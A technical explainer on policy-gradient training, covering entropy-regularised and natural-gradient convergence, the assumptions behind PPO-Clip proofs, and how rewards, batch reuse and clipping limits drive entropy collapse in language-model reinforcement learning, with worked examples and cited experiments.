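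In every row, the policy at T = 1,000 achieves an objective (reward plus τ times entropy) within 0.0005 of the best possible value. The log-odds can therefore be far from their target even when the objective provably converges quickly.

Larger steps don't help much either. Mei and colleagues' contraction result covers step sizes up to 100 at τ = 0.01. With a gap of 1, the first step of that size would take the log-odds from 0 to 50. The worse action would then have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²², and the next step would add only about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to the log-odds.

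### More states, and other ways round the constant

Mei and colleagues also prove the exponential rate for problems with many states, where the constant depends on the square of the smallest action probability that occurs anywhere in training. They show that this probability never reaches zero, but Cen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) that it could still be exponentially small in quantities such as the length of the task or 1/τ.

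More recent work hasn't removed the problem. Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Softmax and Entropy*, derive an explicit but exponentially small constant for gradients estimated from samples. They write that nobody has a polynomial guarantee for softmax policies combined with entropy. They replace the exponential in the policy with a different function and change the entropy term to match. This gives polynomial bounds, but the optimal probabilities then follow a power law in the values, so their log-odds are no longer differences in value.

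Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs*, extend the exponential rate to continuous actions and to policies that share parameters across states. They assume exact gradients and a set of features that can represent the soft action-values of every policy, up to a constant in each state. They acknowledge that the second assumption won't always hold in practice.

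Without entropy regularisation, some long-horizon tasks take far longer to train than the two-action example. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, a survey by Cen and Chi (2023), describes tasks in which plain softmax gradient ascent needs a number of steps doubly exponential in 1/(1 − γ) to get within 0.15 of the optimal value. In such a task, the policy may favour the wrong action throughout training.

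### Natural policy gradient keeps the exponential form

The slowness comes from the factor p(1 − p). An action's logit moves in proportion to the action's probability, so the logits of rare actions hardly move. The *natural policy gradient* removes this factor. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix, the Fisher information, that measures how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. For a policy with separate logits in every state, Cen and Chi give the resulting update as

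θ(s, a) ← θ(s, a) + η A(s, a)/(1 − γ)

The probability no longer appears, so each logit accumulates advantage. In a one-step problem that starts from even odds, the log-odds after training time T are exactly DT, where D is the reward gap. Gaps of 1 and 0.1 give log-odds of 1,000 and 100 at T = 1,000, and their ratio is also 10 at every earlier time. This is a Boltzmann-rational policy with T in place of β. If training stopped early, the agent would seem to make more mistakes, but its log-odds would still be proportional to the differences in reward.

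Cen and colleagues add entropy to the return and get

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s)^(1 − ητ/(1 − γ)) × exp(η Q_soft(s, a)/(1 − γ))

where Q_soft belongs to the old policy. The power on π_old is slightly below 1, so every update shrinks the old log-odds a little before adding the new term. In the one-step problem, the log-odds after t updates are

z = (D/τ) [1 − (1 − ητ)^t]

The bracketed term is the same for every pair of actions, so the policy is again exactly Boltzmann-rational throughout training, with β rising from 0 to 1/τ. At τ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, the log-odds are 100.0 and 10.0, within 0.01% of their targets. The plain gradient gave 7.5 and 4.7 after the same training time.

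In longer problems the action-values change as the policy changes, and then it matters which updates the policy still remembers. Write k = η/(1 − γ) and apply the update repeatedly. Apart from a constant for each state and a fading contribution from the starting policy, this gives

log π_t(a | s) = k [Q_(t−1)(s, a) + (1 − kτ) Q_(t−2)(s, a) + (1 − kτ)² Q_(t−3)(s, a) + ...]

where Q_i is the soft action-value after i updates. Replacing each Q with the corresponding advantage changes only the constant. The log-odds are therefore a discounted sum of past differences in value, with a memory of about 1/(kτ) updates. Without entropy nothing fades, and an advantage from the first update counts as much as one from the last.

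For example, suppose action a leads to a part of the task that the policy handles badly at first. The soft value of a is 0 for the first 1,000 updates and 1 from then on, while the alternative b is always worth 0.5. Let k be 0.4. Without an entropy bonus, the log-odds of a against b fall to −200 and take another 1,000 updates to return to zero. With τ = 0.01, the memory is 250 updates, so the log-odds fall only to −49 and a overtakes b after 171 more updates. So a natural-gradient policy whose training stops early in a long task isn't exactly Boltzmann-rational in its current values, because its probabilities also depend on the values of earlier policies.

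Cen and colleagues prove that with exact soft values, the error in every log-probability shrinks at least as fast as (1 − ητ)^t. This rate does not depend on the smallest action probability. At the largest permitted step, where k = 1/τ, the memory lasts one update, so the new policy is proportional to exp(Q_soft/τ). The error then shrinks at least as fast as γ^t, whatever the temperature. If the soft values contain errors of up to δ, the method still converges at this speed until it reaches an error floor proportional to δ. That floor has a larger effect on the policy's log-odds when the temperature is small, because log-odds are differences in soft value divided by τ. At τ = 0.01, an error of 0.05 in each of two actions' soft values can shift their log-odds by 10.

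The result is somewhat weaker for policies with shared parameters. *Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Natural Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) proves a similar exponential convergence rate for policies whose logits are weighted sums of features, but only down to an error that depends on how well the features can represent the values.

### Where PPO lies between the two

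Theorists classify PPO both ways. Cen and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of natural policy gradient, while *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats it as plain gradient ascent that uses each batch several times.

The first view is easiest to support for a variant of PPO that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping. Suppose each iteration maximises the average advantage minus 1/η times the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. The solution is proportional to π_old(a) exp(ηA(a)), by the algebra for a reference policy in the first section, and this is a natural-gradient step. In Zykova-Myzina and colleagues' Ent-PPO, the KL weight equals the temperature, so the exact solution of each iteration is proportional to exp(Q_soft/τ). This is the largest natural-gradient step that Cen and colleagues allow.

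But such an iteration amounts to a natural-gradient step only if it runs to completion. It starts at the old policy, where the gradient is the plain one and includes the factor p(1 − p). Atari training in the original PPO paper took twelve gradient steps per batch, so each batch's update may have been somewhere between a plain step and a natural one.

Clipping, the usual choice, gives a different result again. If every iteration continues until clipping stops it, only the sign of the advantage matters, as in the three-action example at the end of the first section. In the two-action problem with ε = 0.2, the better action's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.72, then 0.864, whether the gap is 1 or 0.1. Another 20% increase would take it above 1, so in the fourth iteration the clip never stops the probability from rising towards 1.

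Standardising the advantages can have a similar effect. In a batch from this one state, the standard deviation of the advantages is D√(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it cancels D. Without a bonus, the log-odds z then satisfy 2 sinh(z/2) = T, which does not depend on the gap. At T = 1,000, z is 13.8 for both gaps, nearly twice what the plain gradient reached for the larger one.

Most PPO programs use the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If each of the two actions had its own logit and the gradients were exact, this would largely cancel the slowdown from p(1 − p), and it would cancel D as well. Log-odds would rise at a steady pace until the gradients became smaller than the constant that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero, and might reach even distant targets in a practical number of steps.

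In a neural network, however, each parameter affects many states. The states where the policy is still undecided produce most of the gradient, so they determine how much Adam scales it. Gradients from states where the policy is nearly certain get the same scaling, so the tiny factor p(1 − p) still shrinks them. The natural gradient corrects for the probabilities in each state, which Adam can't do with one scale per parameter. Updates made for other states also keep moving the logits in the nearly certain states, in whichever direction the network happens to generalise.

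These calculations are for toy problems, not trained networks, but they suggest that describing PPO as "between plain and natural" is too simple. PPO's log-odds probably grow faster than the plain gradient's, but this is partly because clipping, standardised advantages and Adam discard the size of the advantage. The natural gradient's log-odds can be interpreted because it keeps that size.

### What the convergence proofs for PPO-Clip assume

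Several papers prove that PPO with clipping converges. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) was the first to prove convergence to a globally optimal policy. Its analysis has no entropy bonus, so that policy is the ordinary optimum rather than a soft one.

Their first result covers policies with a separate probability for every action in every state, and gives no convergence rate. It assumes that the algorithm has the true advantages, that every action in every state appears in infinitely many batches, and that no batch contains the same state twice. The second result covers two-layer neural networks, which typically need to be very wide, and gives a rate of 1/√T over T iterations for the best policy found so far. Its policy update also uses actions drawn uniformly at random, whereas standard PPO uses the actions that the current policy took.

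In both cases, Huang and colleagues replace PPO's usual gradient steps with *mirror descent*, which multiplies each probability by the exponential of a gradient. For the clipped objective, each of these inner updates changes an action's log-probability in proportion to its advantage until the clip takes effect. This is the natural-gradient rule, so the proof assumes that updates follow this rule, which is in doubt for ordinary PPO. The rule also explains their finding that the clipping range affects only the constant in the rate, since the range determines how many inner updates have an effect but not how large each one is.

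Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Global Convergence of PPO-Clip*, come closer to this question because they include a KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. They assume exact gradients and no learned value function. With the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), they prove that the policy converges to the global optimum at a linear rate from a suitable starting point. With the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), they prove convergence only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and a linear rate once the policy is near the optimum.

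Reverse KL is standard for language models, and with a uniform reference it is the entropy bonus. For forward KL in a one-step problem, setting the derivative to zero gives optimal probabilities proportional to π_ref(a)/(c − r(a)) for some constant c. This formula has no exponential, so the stronger theorem is about a policy that isn't soft-optimal. Döring and colleagues add that the analysis needs action probabilities bounded away from zero and doesn't cover repeated passes over shuffled data.

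*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves a global guarantee for a simplified PPO with KL regularisation. It shows that the policy stays close enough to its target that the clip never takes effect. The clipped algorithm therefore makes the same updates as an unclipped one, and the unclipped algorithm's guarantee also applies to it.

Papers that model PPO more completely prove less about the policy it reaches. Jin, Li and Wang (2024), in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, show that the clipped algorithm approaches a stationary point and give a rate. Döring and colleagues include the repeated, reshuffled passes over each batch, but they clip symmetrically, leave out KL regularisation and call their constants "huge". *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) adds value functions learned alongside the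 policy, and its guarantee for the policy also concerns stationarity.

A small gradient is weak evidence that a policy's log-odds are near their target. In the two-action problem with τ = 0.01, the gradient on each logit is below 0.0005 at T = 1,000 for gaps of both 0.1 and 1. At that point, the log-odds have covered less than half the distance to their target when the gap is 0.1, and less than a tenth when it is 1.

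## Why does entropy fall during policy-gradient training?

Entropy falls when training makes likely actions more likely or rare actions even rarer. Both happen often when training starts from a competent policy, because its likely actions tend to be the good ones. For small updates, a short formula gives the change in entropy at a single state. The same formula gives the strength of entropy bonus that would hold entropy constant, and it shows that constant entropy is not evidence that a policy is soft-optimal.

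### The covariance rule

Suppose an update to a softmax policy changes the logit of each action a in a state by a small amount δ(a). Adding the same amount to every logit would change nothing, so what matters is how δ(a) compares with its average under the policy, δ̄. The probabilities change by

Δπ(a) ≈ π(a) [δ(a) − δ̄]

The first-order change in entropy is −Σ Δπ(a) [log π(a) + 1]. The 1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero. That leaves

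ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) [δ(a) − δ̄] log π(a) = −Cov(log π, δ)

where the covariance weights each action by its probability. Entropy falls if the logits of likely actions rise more than those of rare ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, adapted the proof from a blog post by Jiacai Liu and used it to explain entropy collapse in language models.

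The training algorithm determines δ. With a separate logit for every action in every state, the natural gradient changes each logit by ηA(a) and the plain gradient changes it by ηπ(a)A(a), where η is the step size. So

natural: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A)

plain: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, πA)

A policy that chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325. If the likely action gets a reward of 1 and the rare one gets 0, their advantages are +0.1 and −0.9. The covariance between log-probability and advantage is then the product of the two probabilities, the difference in log-probability and the difference in advantage, which is 0.09 × 2.197 × 1 = 0.198. A natural-gradient step therefore lowers entropy by 0.198η. If the rewards were swapped, the step would raise entropy by the same amount.

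For a step size of 0.1, the formula predicts entropy changes of −0.0198 and +0.0198, and the exact values are −0.0194 and +0.0201. The plain gradient changes entropy by only 0.0356η in either direction, because its extra factor of π(a) makes it move the log-odds by 0.18η instead of η.

### What each version assumes

The formula with δ holds for any softmax policy, including a neural network, as long as the logits change only a little. Replacing δ with the advantage requires a stronger assumption, because in a network an update to one action also changes the logits of others. Cui and colleagues also average over a fixed distribution of states, but in practice average entropy can change just because the new policy visits different states.

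Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for any differentiable policy. Let u(a) be the gradient of log π(a) with respect to all the policy's parameters, known as the *score vector*, and let L(a) = log π(a) + H, which is the log-probability minus its average. Then

ΔH ≈ −η Σ Σ π(a) π(b) A(a) L(b) u(a)·u(b)

where the sums run over all pairs of actions a and b. This is η times the dot product of two gradients, one of expected reward and one of entropy. If the direction that raises reward also lowers entropy, entropy falls. The products u(a)·u(b) measure how far a push on one action also moves another.

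This version still assumes a small step and an exact average over the policy's actions, and it ignores updates from other states. Petrenko and colleagues get a simpler form by assuming that the score vectors of different actions are perpendicular and equally long. The entropy change is then proportional to −Σ π(a)² A(a) L(a), which is the plain-gradient rule written out.

Separate logits don't satisfy that assumption. In the two-action example, the score vectors point in opposite directions. The rule still holds because the extra terms cancel once the advantages and log-probabilities are centred. This cancellation isn't guaranteed in a transformer, where the products of score vectors are much more complicated.

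### Why the covariance is usually positive

A language model that already solves some maths problems tends to give correct answers a higher probability than wrong ones, so log-probability and advantage are positively correlated from the first update. Cui and colleagues describe this as good calibration.

Training also creates the correlation where it doesn't exist at first. Suppose the better of two actions starts with a probability of 0.1, and the reward gap is 1. Under the natural gradient, entropy rises from 0.325 to its maximum of 0.693 at training time 2.2, when the actions are equally likely. After that, the better action is also the more likely one, so entropy falls towards zero. Starting from a bad policy therefore only delays the fall in entropy, unless actions tie in reward.

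Cui and colleagues tested the plain-gradient rule by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with a version of GRPO that always used fresh data and had no clipping. They treated a whole answer as one action, divided its log-probability by its length, computed the covariance among the answers to each prompt, and averaged over prompts. The covariance and the per-step fall in entropy were both large early in training and then settled at a lower level, following similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout. It was higher for easy prompts than for hard ones, as the calibration account predicts.

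Their abstract describes the match as exact, but the evidence is two curves of similar shape, with no correlation coefficient. Because the test uses whole answers in place of tokens, it also can't check the size of the predicted change. It does support the predicted sign and the general course over training.

They also calculated a covariance for each token by multiplying its centred log-probability by its centred advantage. At the first training step, the average over all tokens was 0.003, while the top half averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. If these figures are a fair guide to entropy, its fall is the small difference between large opposing effects. A few tokens can therefore matter a lot. The top 0.02% averaged 5.654 and contributed more than a third of the net total.

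### How strong a bonus holds entropy constant

An entropy bonus with coefficient τ has the same effect on the gradient as subtracting τ[log π(a) + H] from each action's advantage. With the natural gradient, the rule becomes

ΔH ≈ η [τ Var(log π) − Cov(log π, A)]

The bonus pushes entropy up unless all the actions are equally likely, in which case the variance is zero. Petrenko and colleagues prove the general version, in which the bonus contributes ητ times the squared length of the entropy gradient.

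Entropy stands still when the two terms are equal, which means

Cov(log π, A) / Var(log π) = τ

The left side is the slope of the line that best predicts advantage from log-probability, with each action weighted by its probability. If the slope is steeper than τ, entropy falls, and if it is shallower, entropy rises. (If the program standardises advantages, the slope of the standardised ones is what counts.)

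In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the slope is 1/2.197 = 0.455. A bonus coefficient of 0.01 would cancel only about 2% of the fall. As the policy becomes more certain, the log-odds grow while the reward gap stays the same, so the slope gets shallower. The slope reaches 0.01 when the log-odds are 100, the soft-optimal value for this gap.

At the fixed point of a one-step bonus, every action satisfies A(a) = τ[log π(a) + H], so all the points lie on a line with slope τ. Constant entropy requires only that the best-fitting line has slope τ, however far the points are from it. With two actions, a line always passes through both points, so constant entropy and soft-optimality coincide. With three or more, entropy can stay constant even when the policy is not soft-optimal.

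The first section's policy, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 for actions that have payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, is an example. The slope is 2.16, so a bonus with τ = 2.16 would momentarily hold the policy's entropy constant at 1.04. The soft-optimal policy at that temperature has probabilities of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and an entropy of 1.03. The two policies are hard to tell apart by entropy alone, but the payoffs can be recovered only from the soft-optimal one.

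### Why reusing a batch speeds the fall

PPO and GRPO usually take several gradient steps on each batch. In a one-step problem with exact averages and no clipping or normalisation, ten small steps on one batch have the same effect as one such step on each of ten fresh batches. Reusing a batch therefore makes entropy fall faster per batch, but not per step.

Real batches contain sampling errors, though, which can make the policy more certain even when no action is better than another. Reusing a batch repeats the same errors. Suppose two actions are equally good and equally likely, but one happens to do better in a batch, and each step on that batch moves the log-odds by 0.1. After ten steps the log-odds are 1, and entropy has fallen by 0.11. If each step used a fresh batch, the errors would partly cancel. The log-odds would typically end up about 0.32 from zero, and entropy would fall by only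 about 0.012.

In longer tasks the advantages also go out of date during these steps, because they describe the policy that collected the batch.

Petrenko and colleagues compared GRPO with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), training Qwen3 models on competition maths and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate apps. RLOO took a single gradient step on each batch, while GRPO split each batch into smaller pieces and passed over it twice. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy, and RLOO lost considerably less. This fits the account above, but GRPO also clips its updates and normalises its advantages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing data. Even with fresh data, RLOO can still lose a good deal of entropy when the starting model is well calibrated, because the covariance is positive from the start.

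### One sampled token at a time

The covariance in a state depends on the advantages of all the actions there. GRPO typically samples only one token after a given stretch of text, so it has no advantages for the others. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, therefore work out what a single sampled token does. If only that token's logit rises, by ε, then

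ΔH ≈ −ε S(a), where S(a) = π(a) [log π(a) + H]

Raising the logit of token a lowers entropy if π(a) is above exp(−H) and raises entropy if it is below. This threshold depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other tokens. Suppose a token has probability 0.2. If the remaining 0.8 is spread evenly over 80 other tokens, the threshold is 0.018, so raising the token's logit lowers entropy. If a single other token has the remaining 0.8, the threshold is 0.61, and raising the same logit raises entropy.

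A real GRPO step also lowers the other logits, in proportion to their probabilities. Wang and colleagues show that the change is then

ΔH ≈ −α [S(a) − average S]

where α is the step size times the advantage, and the average is over the policy's own probabilities. The average is positive unless all the tokens are equally likely, so a token needs a higher probability than exp(−H) before rewarding it lowers entropy. Suppose one token has probability 0.5, another has 0.3, and twenty more have 0.01 each. Raising the second token's logit alone would lower entropy. Rewarding it with a GRPO step *raises* entropy, because the step also takes probability away from the first.

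This version also separates the effects of reward and punishment. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, where the likely action is the right one, sampling the likely action lowers entropy by only 0.004η, since its advantage is just 0.1. Sampling the rare action lowers it by 0.32η. Weighted by how often each action is sampled, the average change is −0.0356η, which matches the earlier plain-gradient result. Nine tenths of that change comes from punishing the rare action.

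The balance can be different in a language model, because even a wrong answer consists mostly of likely tokens, and GRPO penalizes all of them. Penalizing likely tokens raises entropy. This may be why Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, found that entropy collapsed rapidly when they trained only on correct answers but stayed high when they trained only on wrong ones.

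Both groups tested the rule by intervening in training, which gives stronger evidence than matching curves because it shows what happens when the supposed cause changes. When Wang and colleagues kept only the updates that rewarded tokens with positive S, entropy fell, and when they kept only those that rewarded tokens with negative S, it rose. The results were reversed for punished tokens. Hao and colleagues classed tokens with probability above 0.8 as likely and those below 0.2 as rare. In one run they removed 10% of the updates that rewarded likely tokens, and in another they removed 10% of those that punished rare ones. In a third run they doubled 10% of the updates that rewarded rare tokens, and in a fourth they doubled 10% of those that punished likely ones. Entropy ended up higher than under ordinary GRPO in all four runs.

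Hao and colleagues also criticise the per-token covariance of Cui and colleagues because it compares each token's log-probability with the average for the whole batch instead of the average in its own state. Suppose a state has two equally likely tokens, each with a log-probability of −0.69. Rewarding either has no first-order effect on entropy. But if the batch average is −0.3, both tokens are below it, and the covariance wrongly predicts that rewarding them will raise entropy. Such errors cancel on average if the advantages in each state average zero. GRPO doesn't ensure this, because it gives every token the advantage of the whole answer.

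To measure the problem, Hao and colleagues compared predicted and actual entropy changes token by token in three Qwen2.5 models. The batch-wide covariance had a correlation of between 0 and 0.05 with the actual changes. Their own formula reached 0.39 to 0.42, or 0.61 to 0.72 when they correlated ranks instead of values. It uses the entropy of the token's own state, along with its probability, its advantage and whether clipping blocks the update. With fresh data and no clipping, a token's contribution is proportional to

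−A(a) π(a) [1 − π(a)] [log π(a) + H]

The GRPO result reduces to this formula if one counts only the change in the sampled token's own logit. The formula therefore has the simpler threshold of exp(−H) and gives the wrong sign for the 0.3 token in the example above.

However, a correlation of about 0.4 means that, as a linear predictor, the formula explains only about 16% of the variance in individual entropy changes. Much of the rest probably comes from shared parameters, because each update combines the effects of every token in the batch. Wang and colleagues argue that single-token effects still dominate when learning rates are small, but they say that a rigorous theory of how the updates interfere remains an open problem.

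## What does PPO's clipping do to entropy?

In language models, clip-high, which limits how much a PPO update can raise an action's probability, lowers entropy, while clip-low, which limits how much an update can reduce it, raises entropy. With the usual limit of 0.2 on both sides, clip-high has the larger effect, so clipping adds to the fall in entropy that the rewards already cause. The directions of these effects may not hold for policies that don't favour a few actions as strongly as language models do.

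### Four cases

Neither clip acts on the first gradient step of each batch. From the second step on, the effect depends on the sign of an action's advantage and on how likely the action was when the policy gathered the batch. With ε = 0.2, an action at 0.9 and an action at 0.01 fare as follows:

| | Likely action (0.9) | Rare action (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | The push lowers entropy, and nothing stops it | The push raises entropy, and clip-high stops it at 0.012 |
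| Negative advantage | The push raises entropy, and clip-low stops it at 0.72 | The push lowers entropy, and clip-low stops it at 0.008 |

Clip-high never limits the likely good action, because its limit would be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, which no probability can reach. The same is true of every action that starts with a probability above 0.833. So clip-high mostly blocks increases in the probability of rarer good actions, and many of those increases would have raised entropy.

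Clip-low can block cuts to the probabilities of both likely and rare actions, but rare actions reach the limit after a much smaller change in log-odds. Cutting a probability by a fifth takes a log-odds shift of 0.23 if it starts at 0.01, and 1.25 if it starts at 0.9. Consistent with this, *CE-GPPO* (2025) reports that likely tokens mostly stayed inside the limits, and that the tokens outside were mostly rare, when training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on maths and code. In practice, then, clip-low mainly prevents further cuts to the probabilities of rare tokens with negative advantages.

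The entropy directions in the table follow from the single-token rule in the previous section. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested these directions in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* by isolating each of the four cases in training. They counted tokens with probability above 0.7 as likely and those below 0.3 as rare. Entropy moved in the predicted direction in all four cases.

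### A higher upper limit

The best-known remedy comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models. In early runs with ordinary PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly, and the sampled answers to some prompts became nearly identical. DAPO raises the upper clipping parameter to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2.

The action with probability 0.01 can now rise to 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012, and the difference compounds. If every batch takes the action exactly to its limit, it reaches 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. With the higher limit, entropy stayed higher and the samples were more varied. DAPO doesn't loosen the lower limit because that would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero, and the policy would then stop sampling them. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adopted the same change for prolonged training and also found that it helped retain entropy.

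Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) replicated this result in *Learning on the Job* by training Qwen3-8B on Codeforces programming problems with several upper clipping limits. At 0.2, entropy fell steadily and test accuracy stayed poor. At higher limits, entropy rose during training and accuracy improved much more. In preliminary runs, 0.32 did significantly better than 0.28. They also tried lowering entropy at the end by continuing training with a limit of 0.2, which helped slightly in maths but not in general.

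Their intuition is that a higher limit rewards correct answers more strongly than it penalises wrong ones, which encourages the policy to stay random. That can't be the whole explanation, since Hao and colleagues found that entropy collapsed when they trained only on correct answers. The effect on entropy depends on which rewarded tokens get the extra push, and the higher limit gives it to tokens that weren't already likely.

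### The entropy change in three parts

Park and colleagues turn the case-by-case argument into a formula. When a clip blocks an action, that action's contribution to the gradient becomes zero, which is equivalent to keeping the contribution and adding a second one that cancels it. The covariance rule for entropy then applies separately to the original contributions and the cancelling ones.

Let u(a) = −log π(a) − H, which is positive for actions more surprising than average. For the natural gradient, the entropy change in a state is approximately proportional to the sum of

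reward term: E[A u]

clip-low term: + E[A⁻ u, over actions with ρ < 1 − ε_low]

clip-high term: − E[A⁺ u, over actions with ρ > 1 + ε_high]

Here A⁺ is the advantage when it is positive, A⁻ is its absolute value when it is negative, and each is zero otherwise. The averages use the current policy's probabilities, and actions outside the stated range contribute zero. The reward term is the same covariance rule as before. The plain gradient gives the same three terms with u(a) replaced by S̄ − S(a), where S(a) = π(a)[log π(a) + H] and S̄ is the average of S.

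If the blocked actions are rarer than average, u is positive for them, so clip-low raises entropy and clip-high lowers it. If they are likely actions, both effects reverse. Park and colleagues therefore need to assume that in each state, one action has a probability of at least 1 − δ, for some small δ. They call this the *heavy-head assumption*. That action's probability is too close to 1 to rise by 20%, and a small update can't cut it by 20% either. Only the remaining actions can cross a limit, and they are all rarer than average.

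The proof covers a policy that has just taken one step on one sampled action, when that action is the head. It also requires δ ≤ log 2 / (4 log(e(N − 1))), where N is the number of possible tokens. For a vocabulary of 150,000, this limit is about 0.013, so the head needs a probability of at least about 0.987.

Park and colleagues measured how often language models meet such a condition. The figures are shares of visited states, for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct during training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems:

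| Training step | Head at least 0.7 | Head at least 0.9 | Head at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 78% | 63% |
| 120 | 95% | 89% | 80% |
| 360 | 97% | 92% | 86% |

Among larger models, before any reinforcement learning on these tasks, the head reached 0.99 in 76% to 86% of states for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, depending on the benchmark, and in 50% to 70% for Llama3-70B-Instruct. So the theorem applies to most states, but not to those with the highest entropy. Its condition is sufficient but not necessary, and only experiments can show what clipping does in the other states.

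### Random rewards

The effect of the clipping terms is easiest to see with the reward term removed. If a coin flip decides each answer's reward, the advantage is independent of the action and E[A u] is zero. Under the covariance rule, entropy should then stay constant, so any systematic drift must have another cause.

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems with rewards that made no action better than any other, using three seeds per setting. Entropy fell when clip-low and clip-high were both 0.2, but rose when clip-high was switched off and clip-low was unchanged. Tightening or loosening either limit moved entropy in the direction the formula predicts, and adding a small KL penalty didn't change the pattern.

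Entropy also fell with symmetric clipping limits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, so the effect isn't specific to Qwen models. It still fell when the coin was biased to 0.3 or 0.7, and when the rewards came from a normal distribution.

Clip-high's effect on entropy outweighs clip-low's even when both limits on the probability ratio are 0.2 from 1, probably in part because the upper limit is closer on a logarithmic scale. A rise to 1.2 changes the log-probability by 0.18, while a fall to 0.8 changes it by 0.22, so random changes of equal size in log-probability reach the upper limit first. The formula also weights actions by their current probability, which is higher for an action that has just become more likely. DAPO's upper limit of 1.28 is 0.25 away in log-probability, slightly further than the lower limit.

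To check the heavy-head condition, Park and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Qwen2.5-1.5B network with random weights, whose policy is close to uniform. They tightened the clipping limits to 0.02 because clipping almost never happened at 0.2. Entropy varied by only about 0.00005 over 30 passes through the data.

This agrees with the formula, since u is close to zero for every action when all are about equally likely. But it's a weak test, because a nearly uniform policy is close to maximum entropy, where small changes in probability hardly affect entropy, whatever causes them. A stronger test would use a policy where most of the clipped actions have high probability, since the formula predicts that both effects change sign in that case.

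### The same effects with real rewards

The formula assumes a separate logit for every action in every state and simple gradient steps, but real training updates a transformer with the AdamW optimiser. Park and colleagues addressed this difference with a matched experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, using real GRPO advantages.

They took checkpoints from steps 120, 240 and 360 of three training runs and used two stored batches for each, which gave 18 starting points and almost 400,000 tokens. At each starting point, they made one ordinary update. They then copied the whole training state, including the optimiser's memory and the random seed, and made a second update in four versions, with no clipping, clip-low only, clip-high only and both. They measured the entropy of the four resulting models on the same stretches of text.

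The average effects on entropy, in thousandths, were:

| | Effect of clip-low | Effect of clip-high |
|---|---|---|
| Other clip off | +0.54 | −1.57 |
| Other clip on | +0.64 | −1.48 |

This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the four versions differ only in clipping and use the same optimiser that engineers use. Entropy ended 0.00094 lower with both clips on than with neither. This difference is small, but it comes from a single update, and the full training runs made 16 updates on each set of sampled answers.

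For these batches, the formula's coefficients for clip-low and clip-high are +0.07 and −0.17 with the plain gradient, and +0.62 and −1.06 with the natural gradient. These coefficients leave out the learning rate, so only their ratios can be compared with the measured effects. Clip-high's effect is 2.3 times as large as clip-low's for the plain gradient, 1.7 times for the natural gradient, and between 2.3 and 2.9 times for AdamW.

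Over whole training runs with real rewards, removing clip-high led to higher entropy and removing clip-low led to lower entropy, in both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct. But entropy in the Qwen model still fell without clip-high, whereas it had risen under random rewards. The reward term therefore also lowers entropy.

Clip-low can also outweigh the reward term. In a sweep over 15 pairs of limits on the same Qwen model, entropy exploded at all three upper limits when the lower limit was 0.1, but not when it was 0.15.

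Park and colleagues then asked whether the extra entropy was useful. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition maths with each clip switched off in turn, and scored it on four maths benchmarks. In the averages below, pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, mean@32 is the share of all attempts that were correct, and the ranges are standard deviations over three runs:

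| Setting | pass@32 | mean@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 53.5 ± 2.7 | 38.0 ± 1.0 |
| Clip-low off | 50.2 ± 4.7 | 35.6 ± 1.8 |
| Clip-high off | 58.5 ± 2.6 | 38.2 ± 3.1 |

Without clip-high, the model solved more problems at least once, while its average accuracy hardly changed. The largest gain was on the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school math competition, where pass@32 rose from 26.3 to 38.2. On the easier MATH-500, pass@32 fell from 88.3 to 85.7 and its standard deviation rose from 1.2 to 11.3, so at least one of the three runs probably went badly. Removing a clip may make training less stable, though three runs are limited evidence.

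### Do random rewards improve reasoning?

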